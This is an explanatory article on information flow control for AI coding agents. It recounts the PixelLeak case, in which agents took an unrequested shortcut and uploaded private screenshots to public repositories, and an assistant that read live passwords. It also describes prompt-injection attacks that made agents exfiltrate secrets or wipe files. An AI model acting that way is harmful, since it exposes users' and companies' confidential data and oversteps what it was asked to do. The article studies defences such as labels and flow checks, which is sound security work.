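# Information flow control for AI agents that leak data through their own shortcuts

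## How an agent leaks data without being attacked

Information flow control (IFC) is a family of computer security techniques for deciding where data may go. An IFC system labels each piece of data, copies the label to everything derived from it, and checks the label before anything reaches a destination. The idea dates from the 1970s, when the concern was ordinary programs on shared computers. IFC now has a new use in AI agents, because an agent reads private files and acts on the outside world in the same session. Agents sometimes publish what they have read without being asked or tricked into it. Whether labels can stop such leaks depends on how the leaks happen.

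### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. A user states a task, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (read this file, run this command, fetch this page) and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives each time it runs. The context consists of standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier call and result. The model runs again on the longer context and produces the next call, until it outputs a final answer instead. Willison, a programmer who blogs about the subject, describes coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code and tools then compile, run or test it, in a loop.

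The model itself only turns text into text. The agent does everything else through tools, and a tool call can have side effects, meaning changes outside the context. Reading a file has almost none, but sending an email has one that no later step in the loop can undo.

A source is a place where data enters the agent, such as a file, a database, a web page or the user's words. A sink is a tool, file or address through which data can leave or take effect. Some tools are both. A web request, for example, brings a page in, but the address it requests can carry data out. A leak is a path from a source that holds private data to a sink that the wrong people can read.

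An agent on a developer's laptop has many ways to leak data because it has no account of its own. The technology consultant Heaton (2026) explains in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent runs as the user, with access to every file the user can open, every server the machine can reach and the keys for changing live systems. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes the other half of the problem: "nothing sits between the model's decision and the shell's execution". The shell is the program that carries out typed commands.

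### The PixelLeak screenshots

*PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026 by Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten of the security company Glow, documents this kind of leak at scale. The setting was GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code. Each project there has a repository, a folder with its full history, which is either private or public. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a page where colleagues review the change before accepting it.

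When a code change affects how a screen looks, reviewers want to see screenshots from before and after, and developers asked their agents to provide them. A person could drag an image into a pull request on GitHub's website, but the agents worked from the command line, and GitHub's command-line program could post only text. So the agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there, where anyone could see them, and linked to them from the private pull request.

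Glow found over 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies, a frontier AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company. In one case, a developer at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent did so, then created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there showing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow got in touch.

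In 93% of cases, the images were likewise in a repository under an employee's own username, which a security team that audits only the company's GitHub account would not check. Some were even harder to find because they were attached to a release (a packaged version of a project), and those attachments do not appear in the repository's list of files.

In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Over 100 public accounts leaked internal work through it. One belonged to a financial services firm and exposed its treasury console, a withdrawal screen for a named client and two recorded walkthroughs of the console for moving money. Glow reports that agents found and used the tool by themselves "at several large organizations", which is fewer than the full third. In the rest, a person may well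 have chosen it, so agents may not be responsible for all of these leaks.

At one software vendor, agents serving several engineers began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads when a similar task comes up. The skill applied to every development ticket, and agents used it to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

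Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The task was to change the header colour in a version of Minesweeper and show the result. The agent's recorded reasoning went roughly as follows. The repository is private, and GitHub cannot display pictures from a private repository in a pull request because "its image proxy fetches anonymously", so the reviewers would see broken images. The reviewers must see the images, but the repository must contain only one file, index.html. The only way to meet both requirements is to host the pictures elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". In this reasoning, the agent mentions privacy only as the technical reason the pictures will not load, and does not consider who else could open the new repository.

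The claim that there was only one way is doubtful. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on to the same command-line program, stores images in a hidden part of the private repository and links to them at an address that only logged-in users with access can open. That might have broken the rule about index.html, but the agent could also have left the screenshots on the laptop and told the developer to drag them in. The rule slightly biased the laboratory run, since it kept the images out of the repository before the agent had considered anything else. Glow calls the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations. It may be, but one run on a toy project cannot establish that.

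### How far to trust the account

Glow sells security software for employees' computers, so it stands to gain from a large leak that company security teams overlooked. Press coverage adds little independent support for its numbers. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) repeats the figures and attributes them to Glow. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives a more exact count of organisations. Glow's own page gives the number of repositories as both over 900 and over 1,000. Glow has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check the counts. The figures are best read as rough estimates of the leak's scale.

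The mechanism is better supported, because GitHub independently confirmed the obstacle. On 1 September 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its command-line program could now attach images and videos to pull requests, and that earlier versions "only wrote text". It mentioned coding agents among the beneficiaries. That was eight days before Glow began warning the affected organisations and four weeks before it published, so the gap behind PixelLeak had largely closed by the time the public heard of it. Markovic, on 30 September, still described image upload as something that works only in the browser. The gap remains for users who have not updated the program and for those on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, which the new feature does not cover. An agent with a saved skill for public hosting would presumably also keep following it. Agents will run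 into other missing features, so fixing this one does little to solve the general problem.

### A missing configuration file

A second case appeared in November 2026, with thinner evidence. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an AI coding assistant on a routine code review could not find its configuration file, which holds a program's settings. It read all the variables on the computer instead, including live production passwords. The exposed data also included access tokens for a personnel system, and the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

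This case deserves less weight than PixelLeak. Much of the story relies on the assistant's own admission, and a model's statement about its past conduct is weak evidence of what it did. The article is also tagged with the name of NordLayer, a security vendor. Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026), written a month earlier, covers the NordLayer product that lets employers monitor that use.

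The example of the assistant with the missing file is still useful because the problem began at the source. The assistant took in far more data than the task needed, whereas the PixelLeak agents handled data they were supposed to handle but sent it to the wrong sink. Once a password is in the context, any later tool call may leak it into a log, a code change or a message. A check at the moment of reading is the last chance to keep the password out of the model's input.

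### Planted text, mistakes and shortcuts

Most security work on agents concerns attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys it as an instruction. Heaton describes a test in which the security firm Adversa AI ran GitHub's agent Copilot CLI in a mode that does not ask for approval. The agent read a web page containing scrambled instructions, which safety filters could not read, and the means of unscrambling them. It unscrambled the instructions and followed them, and 28 seconds later the contents of a file of production secrets arrived on the attacker's server. One model did this in half of the attempts, while two others refused. Injection can also do harm other than leaking data. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker who planted a prompt in Amazon's coding assistant Q that directed it to wipe users' files.

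An agent can leak data by mistake, without an attacker. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports findings from the security firm Apiiro. When a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about an action, the program records the approval in a local settings file, sometimes with a secret in it, and many of those files ended up in public repositories. Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in project histories, shared settings and stored chat transcripts. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites a broader finding from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, that code changes made with AI help leaked secrets at twice the human rate in 2025. That comparison does not separate the effect of the tools from the habits of the people who use them.

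A shortcut is a way of finishing a task that the user did not specify and that has an effect the user did not ask for. It differs from a mistake because the leak is how the agent finishes the task. In PixelLeak, if the screenshot repository had been private, the reviewers would have seen broken images and the task would have failed, so an agent under pressure to finish had some reason to expose the screenshots. The secrets in Claude Code's settings files were leaked by mistake, since the developer's work would have gone on much as before without them there.

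Real incidents do not always fit a single category. The assistant with the missing file seems to have taken a shortcut in what it read and then made a mistake with what it had. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent for help with a technical problem (Bonner, 2026, *AI Agents in Production*). *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents from the vendor Oso, records that an action nobody had approved then exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. This could be called a mistake or a shortcut. Cases without an attacker are not rare. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the vendor Cyera, counts 188 such cases in which agents did harm. The idea is also familiar in security practice, where the standard definitions of an insider threat are based on access rather than intent (McDaniel, 2026, *AI Insider Threat*).

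Defences against injection can miss shortcuts because they need outside text to act on. They typically scan incoming text for hidden commands, train the model to refuse them, or mark outside text as untrusted so that it cannot steer the agent. PixelLeak involved no outside text. The request came from an authorised developer, the code from the company's own repository, and the screenshots from the agent itself, which created the public repository using the developer's login. Two of the models in Adversa's test refused the planted instructions, but in PixelLeak the only instruction was to show the reviewers a picture. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour is also a poor guide to which upload is a leak, because normal work can set off its alarms. Sophos, which makes such software, found that ordinary agent work triggered rules meant for intruders, and that some of it looked the same as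 an intruder's activity.

Companies do have protections that apply whatever the cause of a leak. Human approval makes the agent wait for a person before a risky call, but it depends on the attention of someone who may have clicked through fifty such requests that day. A fixed sandbox limits the agent to set files and network addresses. NVIDIA recommends this, along with keeping secrets out of the agent's reach, but the sandbox must still let an agent that prepares pull requests connect to GitHub. Content scanners search files for passwords and personal details, but Glow warns that they read only text, not images.

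In other circumstances, a developer might properly allow an agent to take a screenshot, create a public repository and upload an image. Here, these actions caused a leak because of where the image's contents came from and who could see them after the upload. Can a system track both the source of data and who can read its destination while a language model copies, rewrites and summarises it, and still let the agent do its work?

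## Labels, lattices and the rule for permitted flows

File permissions control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly makes a copy that Harry can read. The permissions allow this because Dick's programs may read the file and may also create new files and share them. In PixelLeak, nobody supplied a program that secretly copied data, but the gap was the same, since no check connected what the agents could read with where they could publish it.

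### Denning's model

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed controlling the movement of data as well as access to it. In the model, every file, variable and user has a label, which Denning called a security class. The expression A → B means that data labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. When a program combines data labelled A with data labelled B, the result takes the label A ⊕ B, the join of the two.

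Suppose a program computes a value from inputs labelled A₁ to Aₙ and puts it in a place labelled B. The flow is secure only if

A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

Data may move only to a destination at least as restricted as everything used to produce the data. Some destinations have a fixed label, so a value that fails this test cannot enter them. For example, a public repository stays public whatever an agent uploads. Other destinations have a label that rises to match what enters them, so an agent's own context becomes more restricted as the agent reads restricted data.

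Denning argued that labels must form a lattice if the rule is to be consistent. First, → must be a partial order. Data may always stay at its own label, two different labels may not each flow to the other (one of them would be redundant), and if A → B and B → C, then A → C. This last condition, transitivity, makes step-by-step checking possible. If A may not flow to C, then no intermediate label B can both receive data from A and pass it on to C. A checker that approves each step has therefore approved the whole sequence, and an agent can't get around the rule by moving a secret through a temporary file and a draft note. Sandhu mentions a reasonable policy that breaks transitivity, in which secret data may leave only after a sanitising program has cleaned it, and says that systems usually treat such cases as exceptions.

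The model also requires a finite set of labels and a lowest label, for data that may go anywhere. The join must be the least restrictive label that can receive both inputs. A higher label would be just as safe, but the data would carry the unnecessary restriction through every later step.

Denning gives the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of record types, and data may flow only to a place whose label includes every type in the data's label. A report that draws on medical and financial records can go only where both are allowed. Medical data may not flow to a place labeled only for financial data, or the reverse. A single scale from unclassified to top secret cannot express that restriction.

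### Secrecy and trust

Denning's model covers an older one from military computing, which Bell and LaPadula set out in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In Sandhu's simplified version, a program may read only data at or below its own level and write only to places at or above it. The second rule stops a program running at the secret level from writing to an unclassified file, even if ordinary permissions would allow it. Sandhu notes that this rule applies to programs and not to people. A person with secret clearance is trusted to write an unclassified memo without putting secrets in it, but a program is not, because it may have hidden functions. An agent counts as a program in this scheme, even though it acts under a person's login.

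Bell and LaPadula's rules protect confidentiality. Biba later proposed the same kind of rules for integrity, to keep unreliable data from flowing into places that need reliable data. Sandhu shows that reversing the order of the labels converts one set of rules into the other. A single mechanism can therefore enforce both, provided that "untrusted" counts as the more restricted label. That label restricts what the data may influence, even though anyone may often read it.

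Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, apply both ideas to agents. Sensitive data should not flow to a destination that lacks authority to receive it, and untrustworthy data should not influence an action that requires trustworthy inputs.

### Labels for an agent's data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that applies these lattices to an agent's tool calls. In its simplest confidentiality lattice, data may flow from public to secret but not the reverse. In its simplest integrity lattice, data may flow from trusted to untrusted but not the reverse. Each piece of data takes one label from each lattice, so the product of the two lattices has four combined labels. A flow must satisfy both orders.

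| Combined label | Example in a coding agent | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The user's request | All four labels |
| Trusted, secret | Code from a private repository | Trusted, secret; untrusted, secret |
| Untrusted, public | A stranger's bug report on a public project | Untrusted, public; untrusted, secret |
| Untrusted, secret | A summary of the private code and the bug report | Untrusted, secret only |

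The private code and the bug report have labels that cannot flow to each other. The join of the two labels is (untrusted, secret), so a summary of both the code and the report is more restricted than either.

Costa and colleagues also use a readers set, a list of the people allowed to read the data, because a label of "secret" does not record who they are. The join of two readers sets is their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, then only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both. Removing readers moves a label up the order, so public data, which everyone may read, is at the bottom, and data that nobody may read is at the top. Integrity labels can instead list everyone who could have written the data, and their join is the union.

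With reader sets, Denning's rule becomes a check before each tool call that sends data out. The call may go ahead only if everyone who can read the destination is in the data's reader set. The destination's readers are the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat.

### Priya's sales figures

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this check to a case without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales and carries the label {Alex, Priya}. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but is not allowed to see the numbers early. Its label is {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

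{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on the list, so the agent may not send him a reply without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply automatically. The label records this difference, so the model doesn't have to judge whether sales figures are sensitive.

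Priya is not on the list, so by the same calculation the agent also needs approval to answer her, even with a one-line thank-you. Microsoft does not mention this drawback. The label reflects what the agent has read because it is hard to tell which parts shaped the reply.

### The screenshot under the same rule

The PixelLeak agent verified a fix to a billing screen with a screenshot. Suppose that the people with access to the private repository may also see the billing records on the screen. The screenshot's readers set is then that group. The plain confidentiality rule blocks the agent from uploading the screenshot to a public repository, because anyone on the internet could read it there and most of those people are not in the group. The rule would allow the agent to attach the same image to the private pull request, whose readers are all in the group. The checker needs only the two lists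 of readers to decide, so it does not have to recognise the upload as a shortcut or find a planted instruction.

The integrity label does not help here because PixelLeak involved no untrusted data. A system that only kept untrusted data away from risky actions would allow the upload. A confidentiality rule with an exception for trusted contexts, such as the one in Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages, would also allow it.

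The choice of lattice also affects which flows are permitted. In the real case, the screenshots showed a utility company's billing records, which perhaps only some of the manufacturer's staff should see. A system with only public and private labels would treat the private pull request as safe. One with accurate readers sets might refuse it as well, because some developers with access to the code have no legitimate reason to read the records. A crude label is enough to keep the screenshots out of a public repository, but limiting them to the right readers inside a company requires an accurate record of who may see what.

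Both results assume that someone supplied the checker with the correct label for the screenshot and the fact that the new repository was public.

### How a label reaches the agent

Microsoft's prototypes pass labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Microsoft puts the labels in the metadata field of MCP requests and results, so that software without label support can still use the tools. One label can cover a whole result, or individual fields can have their own. The text of a chat message, for instance, can have a narrower readers set than the rest of the request.

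A server can also publish a policy for each tool in its metadata. The policy checks a proposed call and returns allow, deny or ask. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel can fetch the channel's current members and compare them with the people allowed to read the message. If some members aren't allowed to read it, the user is asked for approval and shown their names. This is more useful than a general warning that a message may be sensitive.

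Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's own MCP server. According to Microsoft, files and issues (bug reports or requests on a project's page) are public and untrusted if they come from public repositories, and private and trusted if they come from private ones. The documentation for the server's label code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), explains that files in public repositories are untrusted because anyone may propose changes to them, while files in private repositories are trusted because only collaborators can add changes. But this May 2026 version treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories, because an attacker could control the text.

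Treating all private files as trusted is a simplification, because collaborators often copy in outside code and documents, and the server labels these as trusted too.

The GitHub label contains the word "private" instead of a list of readers. The agent's software gets the list from GitHub when data is about to leave, so the list is current. This probably also saves many requests. The developer gokhanarkan (2026) calculated in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* that, under an earlier design with full lists in the labels, a search with results from 30 private repositories would need 60 extra requests.

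### Support in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

Labels have no effect unless the agent's software tracks and checks them. As of June 2026, support was experimental. GitHub's server added labels only if the user turned them on in its configuration. GitHub Copilot CLI could enforce them only when a hidden setting, called a feature flag, was on. It checked selected tools from GitHub's server but not every tool, and it did not support other MCP servers. The PixelLeak agents published their images from the command line, which such partial coverage could easily have missed.

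Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, included a Python version of FIDES, with a .NET version still to come. It uses the confidentiality levels public, private and user identity, which covers personal details and credentials. The developer labels the data that each source returns and sets limits on each sink. For example, the developer can restrict a tool that posts public comments to data labeled "public", and can prevent a tool that writes files from running in an untrusted context. Developers can also run the system without blocking anything, to see which calls it would have stopped.

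For MCP servers that do not produce labels, Microsoft released an open-source gateway that sits between the server and the agent and adds them. Each tool needs a description of its output format, a Python function that works out the label of its result, and a policy, which can be a built-in one. Microsoft had done this for selected tools in its own workplace servers. A company whose agents use hundreds of tools would have to do it for each one and update the functions as the tools change.

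### Tools that nobody labelled

A developer who connects many tools will forget to label some, and the outcome then depends on the default label. Microsoft has described the Agent Framework's default in two ways. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives it as trusted and public, while Microsoft's reference documentation gives it as untrusted and public. The documentation describes this as failing closed, meaning that a forgotten label leads to a refusal instead of a leak.

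That is true of integrity, since untrusted is the cautious choice. For confidentiality, the default fails open in both versions, because public is the least restrictive label. Suppose a developer adds a tool that looks up customers in a database and forgets to label it. The customer records count as public, so the tool for posting public comments will accept them. The leak may still be blocked by luck, if the agent has read something else with a private label in the same session. Developers can change the default to private, which is safer but stops the agent from publishing anything after it has used an unlabelled tool.

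Microsoft also suggests deriving labels from hints that MCP tools can already provide. Data from a tool that requires a login would be labeled private, and data from a tool that reaches the open internet would be labeled untrusted. The login rule would have protected the customer records. Similar hints can determine when a tool may run. A tool that only reads from a closed system may always run, one that only reads from the open internet may run if everything in the request is public, and one that can destroy data may need the user's approval. These examples don't cover a tool that adds something to a public place without destroying anything, such as one that uploads a screenshot there.

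In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a label consists of a set of readers and a level of trust. If a tool has no label, the system marks its output "unknown" instead of choosing a default. This is not a point in the lattice between trusted and untrusted. The system keeps the part of the label it has established and a list of the sources it has yet to resolve, and the agent can go on working with the data.

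When a check depends on missing label information, for instance when the agent tries to send the data out, APPA runs a cast, a registered procedure that works out a definite label for the source. Each cast has a ceiling that limits how permissive the label may be. If no cast applies, or the cast fails, APPA refuses the call.

Suppose an unlabelled tool took the billing screenshot. The agent could crop the image and save it locally without interruption. Uploading it to a public repository would trigger a cast, which might look up who has access to the billing system. If the ceiling were "company employees", even a faulty lookup could not label the image public, so APPA would refuse the upload.

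Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no cast can loosen a label that the system has already established. They also prove that any call that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete labels, provided that each cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. A carelessly written cast with a permissive ceiling would do as much damage as a carelessly chosen label. With this approach, developers can start with incomplete labels and still have refusal as the fallback.

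### When a label is wrong

Denning's rule guarantees that no permitted step sends labelled data to the wrong people, as long as each source's label is at least as restrictive as it should be and the checker knows everyone who can read each sink. Girrens and Wang explicitly assume that whoever deploys the agent has set up the labels and tool policies correctly, and Kravchenko and colleagues include tool descriptions and casts among the parts that the user must trust. If a label is too permissive, everything derived from the data inherits the error, and later checks don't detect it.

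GitHub's developers nearly introduced such an error. When a search returns issues from several repositories, the combined result needs one label. In gokhanarkan's first draft, a single public repository made the whole result public, including issues from private ones. The draft's own test expected this result, so it passed. An automated reviewer commented on three other points. A human reviewer then objected that a reader of the combined result must have access to every private repository in it, and gokhanarkan reversed the rule before the change went in on 13 May 2026. The mistake is easy to make with readers sets, where a more restrictive label means a shorter list.

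A companion change for searching repositories at first labelled all results public, because the user who ran the search could already see them. But results that one user may read are not necessarily open to everyone. According to the documentation published on 18 May, repository search also uses the corrected rule.

If GitHub's server cannot determine whether a repository is private, it omits the label, because defaulting to "public" could mislabel a private repository. This is safe only if the agent's software treats unlabeled data as possibly private. Software that used the Agent Framework's default would label the data "public".

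A label that is too strict is safer than one that is too permissive, but it is more noticeable because it blocks legitimate work and people complain. Overly permissive labels interrupt no one, so developers who adjust labels in response to complaints will tend to loosen them.

Labels based on location also fail to identify confidential data that has already leaked. GitHub's server labels a file "public" if the repository that holds it is public. Once an agent has put an internal screenshot in a public repository, the server will label it "public" for every agent that reads it there, and the confidentiality rule will let those agents copy it anywhere.

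## Tracking data through a language model

A correct label on a billing screenshot protects the records only while it stays with the data. The data passes through a language model between source and sink, and the model may quote it, paraphrase it or reduce it to a single word. The software around the model must then label the output without information about how the model produced it.

### Why ordinary taint tracking fails

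Taint tracking records which sources may have influenced a value. When an ordinary program copies a phone number, the tracker also copies the mark that records the number's source. When the program combines two values, the result gets the marks of both. TaintDroid, a system from 2010, tracked private data through Android apps this way. It could do so because every instruction in a program has known inputs and a known output.

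Programmers can fix the label rules for ordinary operations in advance, but every input to a language model may affect its output, as Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Searching the output for copied text doesn't solve the problem, because the model can reword what it read. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in its memo, but to reword it. The memo then reveals the patient's lung cancer and treatment in an analyst's polished language.

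*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel. Its capacity ranges from zero, when none of the input reaches the output, to full, when the output preserves all of it. A tracker can rarely predict where in this range a call will fall.

### The conservative method

FIDES, the Microsoft design, assumes that everything had an influence. It keeps a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the session, and gives that label to whatever the model writes next. For a simple agent, the algorithm of Costa and colleagues amounts to this:

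```
context       = standing instructions and the user's request
context_label = join of their labels       (normally trusted, public)

repeat:
    reply       = model(context)
    reply_label = context_label
    add reply to context

    if reply is a final answer:
        return reply with reply_label

    if the policy forbids this tool call with reply_label:
        stop

    result        = run the tool call
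    result_label  = join(reply_label, labels of all data the tool read)
    give result_label to any data the tool wrote
    add result to context
    context_label = join(context_label, result_label)
```

The reply's label applies to the choice of tool and the tool's inputs. The tool's result gets the same label, because the request may have contained private data. For example, if an agent includes a client's name in a web search, the results page reveals the name.

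The tracker never examines the text, so paraphrasing or translating it can't remove a label. Once the agent reads a correctly labeled source, every later call in the session is at least as restricted as that source. This matters for shortcuts because an agent whose call is refused may look for another way to finish the task. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the software reported each refusal to the model so that it could try another way. Any other route to a public place would face the same check with the same label, as long as that route is identified as a sink.

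### Label creep in five steps

Suppose Ann asks an agent to fix a billing screen. Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana all have access to the private repository, but Carl isn't allowed to see billing records. The agent takes five steps.

| Step | Tool call | Who may read the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the product's public manual | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 | Read the private code and run its tests | Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana | {Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana} |
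| 3 | Take a screenshot of the billing screen | Ann, Ben, Dana | {Ann, Ben, Dana} |
| 4 | Check Ann's calendar for a time to hold the review | Ann | {Ann} |
| 5 | Post "All tests pass" on the pull request | None: the system refuses the call | {Ann} |

Ben, Carl and Dana can all read the pull request, but none of them is in the context label by step 5. The comment contains nothing private, and the agent could have posted it after step 2. Later steps can't restore the lost readers, because a join can only remove names. If the agent reads the public manual again, even the new copy gets the label {Ann}, because the model wrote the request after seeing Ann's calendar.

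This is label creep, the steady rise of the context label until most actions fail the check or need approval. The method blocks the PixelLeak upload, and would have blocked it at any point after step 2, but it blocks the harmless comment for the same reason.

Costa and colleagues tested the conservative checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that can be run with or without planted attacks. Without attacks, an agent running GPT-4o completed 75% of the office tasks, 99% of the banking tasks and 93% of the Slack tasks. With the checks on, these figures fell to 37%, 38% and 20%. The completion rate for travel tasks did not fall, because many of them use tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text. The checks also reduced the number of attacks that actually succeeded from 152 to none.

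Many of the lost tasks failed because of trust labels rather than readers sets. Banking tasks, for instance, often require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which makes the context untrusted. The test had no user to approve refused calls, so it shows the worst case for task completion. A stronger model would probably not recover much of the loss, since the same labels would apply. The full version of FIDES recovers some of it by keeping tool results in variables that the model does not see.

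### Re-running the model on fewer documents

In Ann's session, the calendar did not influence the comment. Siddiqui and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, test for such influence by checking whether the model would have written much the same thing without the restricted data.

Their system first runs the model normally on a request x and a set of documents C, which gives an answer y. It then considers each less restrictive label in turn and keeps only the documents C′ which that label allows. The label is acceptable if

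U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

Here, U measures how well the documents predict the answer, and λ is the loss the developer will tolerate. For an answer of n tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, U is −(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n), the negative of a standard measure called perplexity. Once the system has found the least restrictive acceptable label, it runs the model again on C′ alone, returns the new answer with that label, and discards the original.

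The second run makes the method safe because it produces the final output without the excluded documents. A planted instruction or an ordinary error might distort the estimate of influence, but this would make the answer worse rather than leak those documents. The choice of which documents to exclude still depends on all of them, so it could in principle reveal a little about their contents.

In Ann's case, a second run without the screenshot and the calendar would still have the test results, so it should produce the same comment, with the label {Ann, Ben, Carl, Dana}. A second run would not help with uploading the screenshot, since the agent cannot post the image without using it.

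The published tests used Llama-2, a model family from 2023. The hardest test had 64 questions, each with 14 documents that all had different labels, so over 16,000 combinations of labels were possible. The method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions. When the researchers instead asked the models which documents they had used, the larger model was right for 13% of the questions and the smaller for 2%.

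On news articles, the method relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible with the smaller model. A third test used 40 agent conversations, in half of which the untrusted search results were unnecessary. The method relaxed the label in 17 of those 20 conversations with the smaller model and in 19 with the larger one. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the conversations were short. The conversations also tested only trust labels, although the same search works for sets of readers.

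The main weakness is the number of extra runs the search can need. With two labels, such as public and secret, it needs few. When labels are sets of permitted readers, every document may have a different set, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting material that the model cannot ignore, so the label never improves and the agent stays blocked.

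### Screening the context before each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long search by guessing what the next step needs. Before the model writes its next tool call, a screener marks the relevant parts of the session's history. The system joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one. The model writes the call from this edited history, and the system checks the call against the joined label. If the check fails, the user decides whether to allow it.

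The researchers built two screeners. One is a language model that reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and identifies the ones that matter. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much each input token contributed to an output. A small open model supplies the scores, and a neural network trained on 40 labelled test cases uses them to classify whether each region matters. This classifier was right about 81% of the time on new data.

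The screener's error rate of nearly one in five would be alarming if the label depended on the screener alone. But the system also hides from the model whatever the screener left out, as in the work of Siddiqui and colleagues. The user therefore gets unnecessary questions when the screener marks too much, and the model lacks something it needs when the screener marks too little.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer tasks than an undefended agent when it used the language model as screener, and 7.4% fewer when it used attention scores. Completion rates were much lower on Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of them require the agent to act on content from an untrusted website. As in the FIDES test, the system refused doubtful calls without asking anyone.

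Zhong and colleagues also tested leaks without an attacker, which is closer to the problem of shortcuts. They wrote 37 payment, flight and shopping tasks in which private data was already in the context or came from a tool. A system that asks the user before every call asked unnecessarily in 30% of cases. RTBAS did so in 8% with the language model and 16% with attention scores. Both versions also failed to ask in 11% of cases where a question was due. They had hidden private data that the task legitimately needed, such as a card number for a booking. (The printed definitions of these two error rates are the wrong way round, but the discussion makes the meaning clear.)

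These results suggest that screening can remove most needless approvals, although the researchers wrote the tasks and decided which answers were correct themselves. Screening also roughly doubled the average time on banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7, because the system needs at least one extra model call for each step.

### Measuring influence directly

Conservative tracking misses no labelled source, but it blocks harmless actions. A system that drops labels based on an estimate, without rerunning the model with the data hidden, blocks fewer actions but can miss flows. The number it misses depends on the quality of the estimate.

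*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical measure of influence. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. GIF considers small random changes U to the embeddings of one stretch of the input and measures how much the next output token Y reveals about them. This quantity is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero if the changes have no effect on the output.

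Computing this exactly is not practical for a large model, so GIF uses an approximation:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

Read from the right, M starts with J, which describes how a small change in the embeddings moves the model's internal state. W converts that state into a score for every possible next token, and F measures how much a change in the scores alters the probabilities. I is the identity matrix, and τ sets the size of the random changes. A large value means the output is sensitive to that part of the input.

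In one example, an agent screens job applications, and an applicant's CV contains a hidden order to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, which the agent follows. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted order, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest. A policy can then flag decisions dominated by untrusted text, instead of every decision the agent makes after reading a CV.

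Štorek and colleagues proved, and checked in the proof language Lean, that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ, so GIF does not underestimate the influence of very small changes. But a leak usually involves a large change, and sensitivity to tiny changes is only indirect evidence of whether the output would differ if the billing record contained another customer's details.

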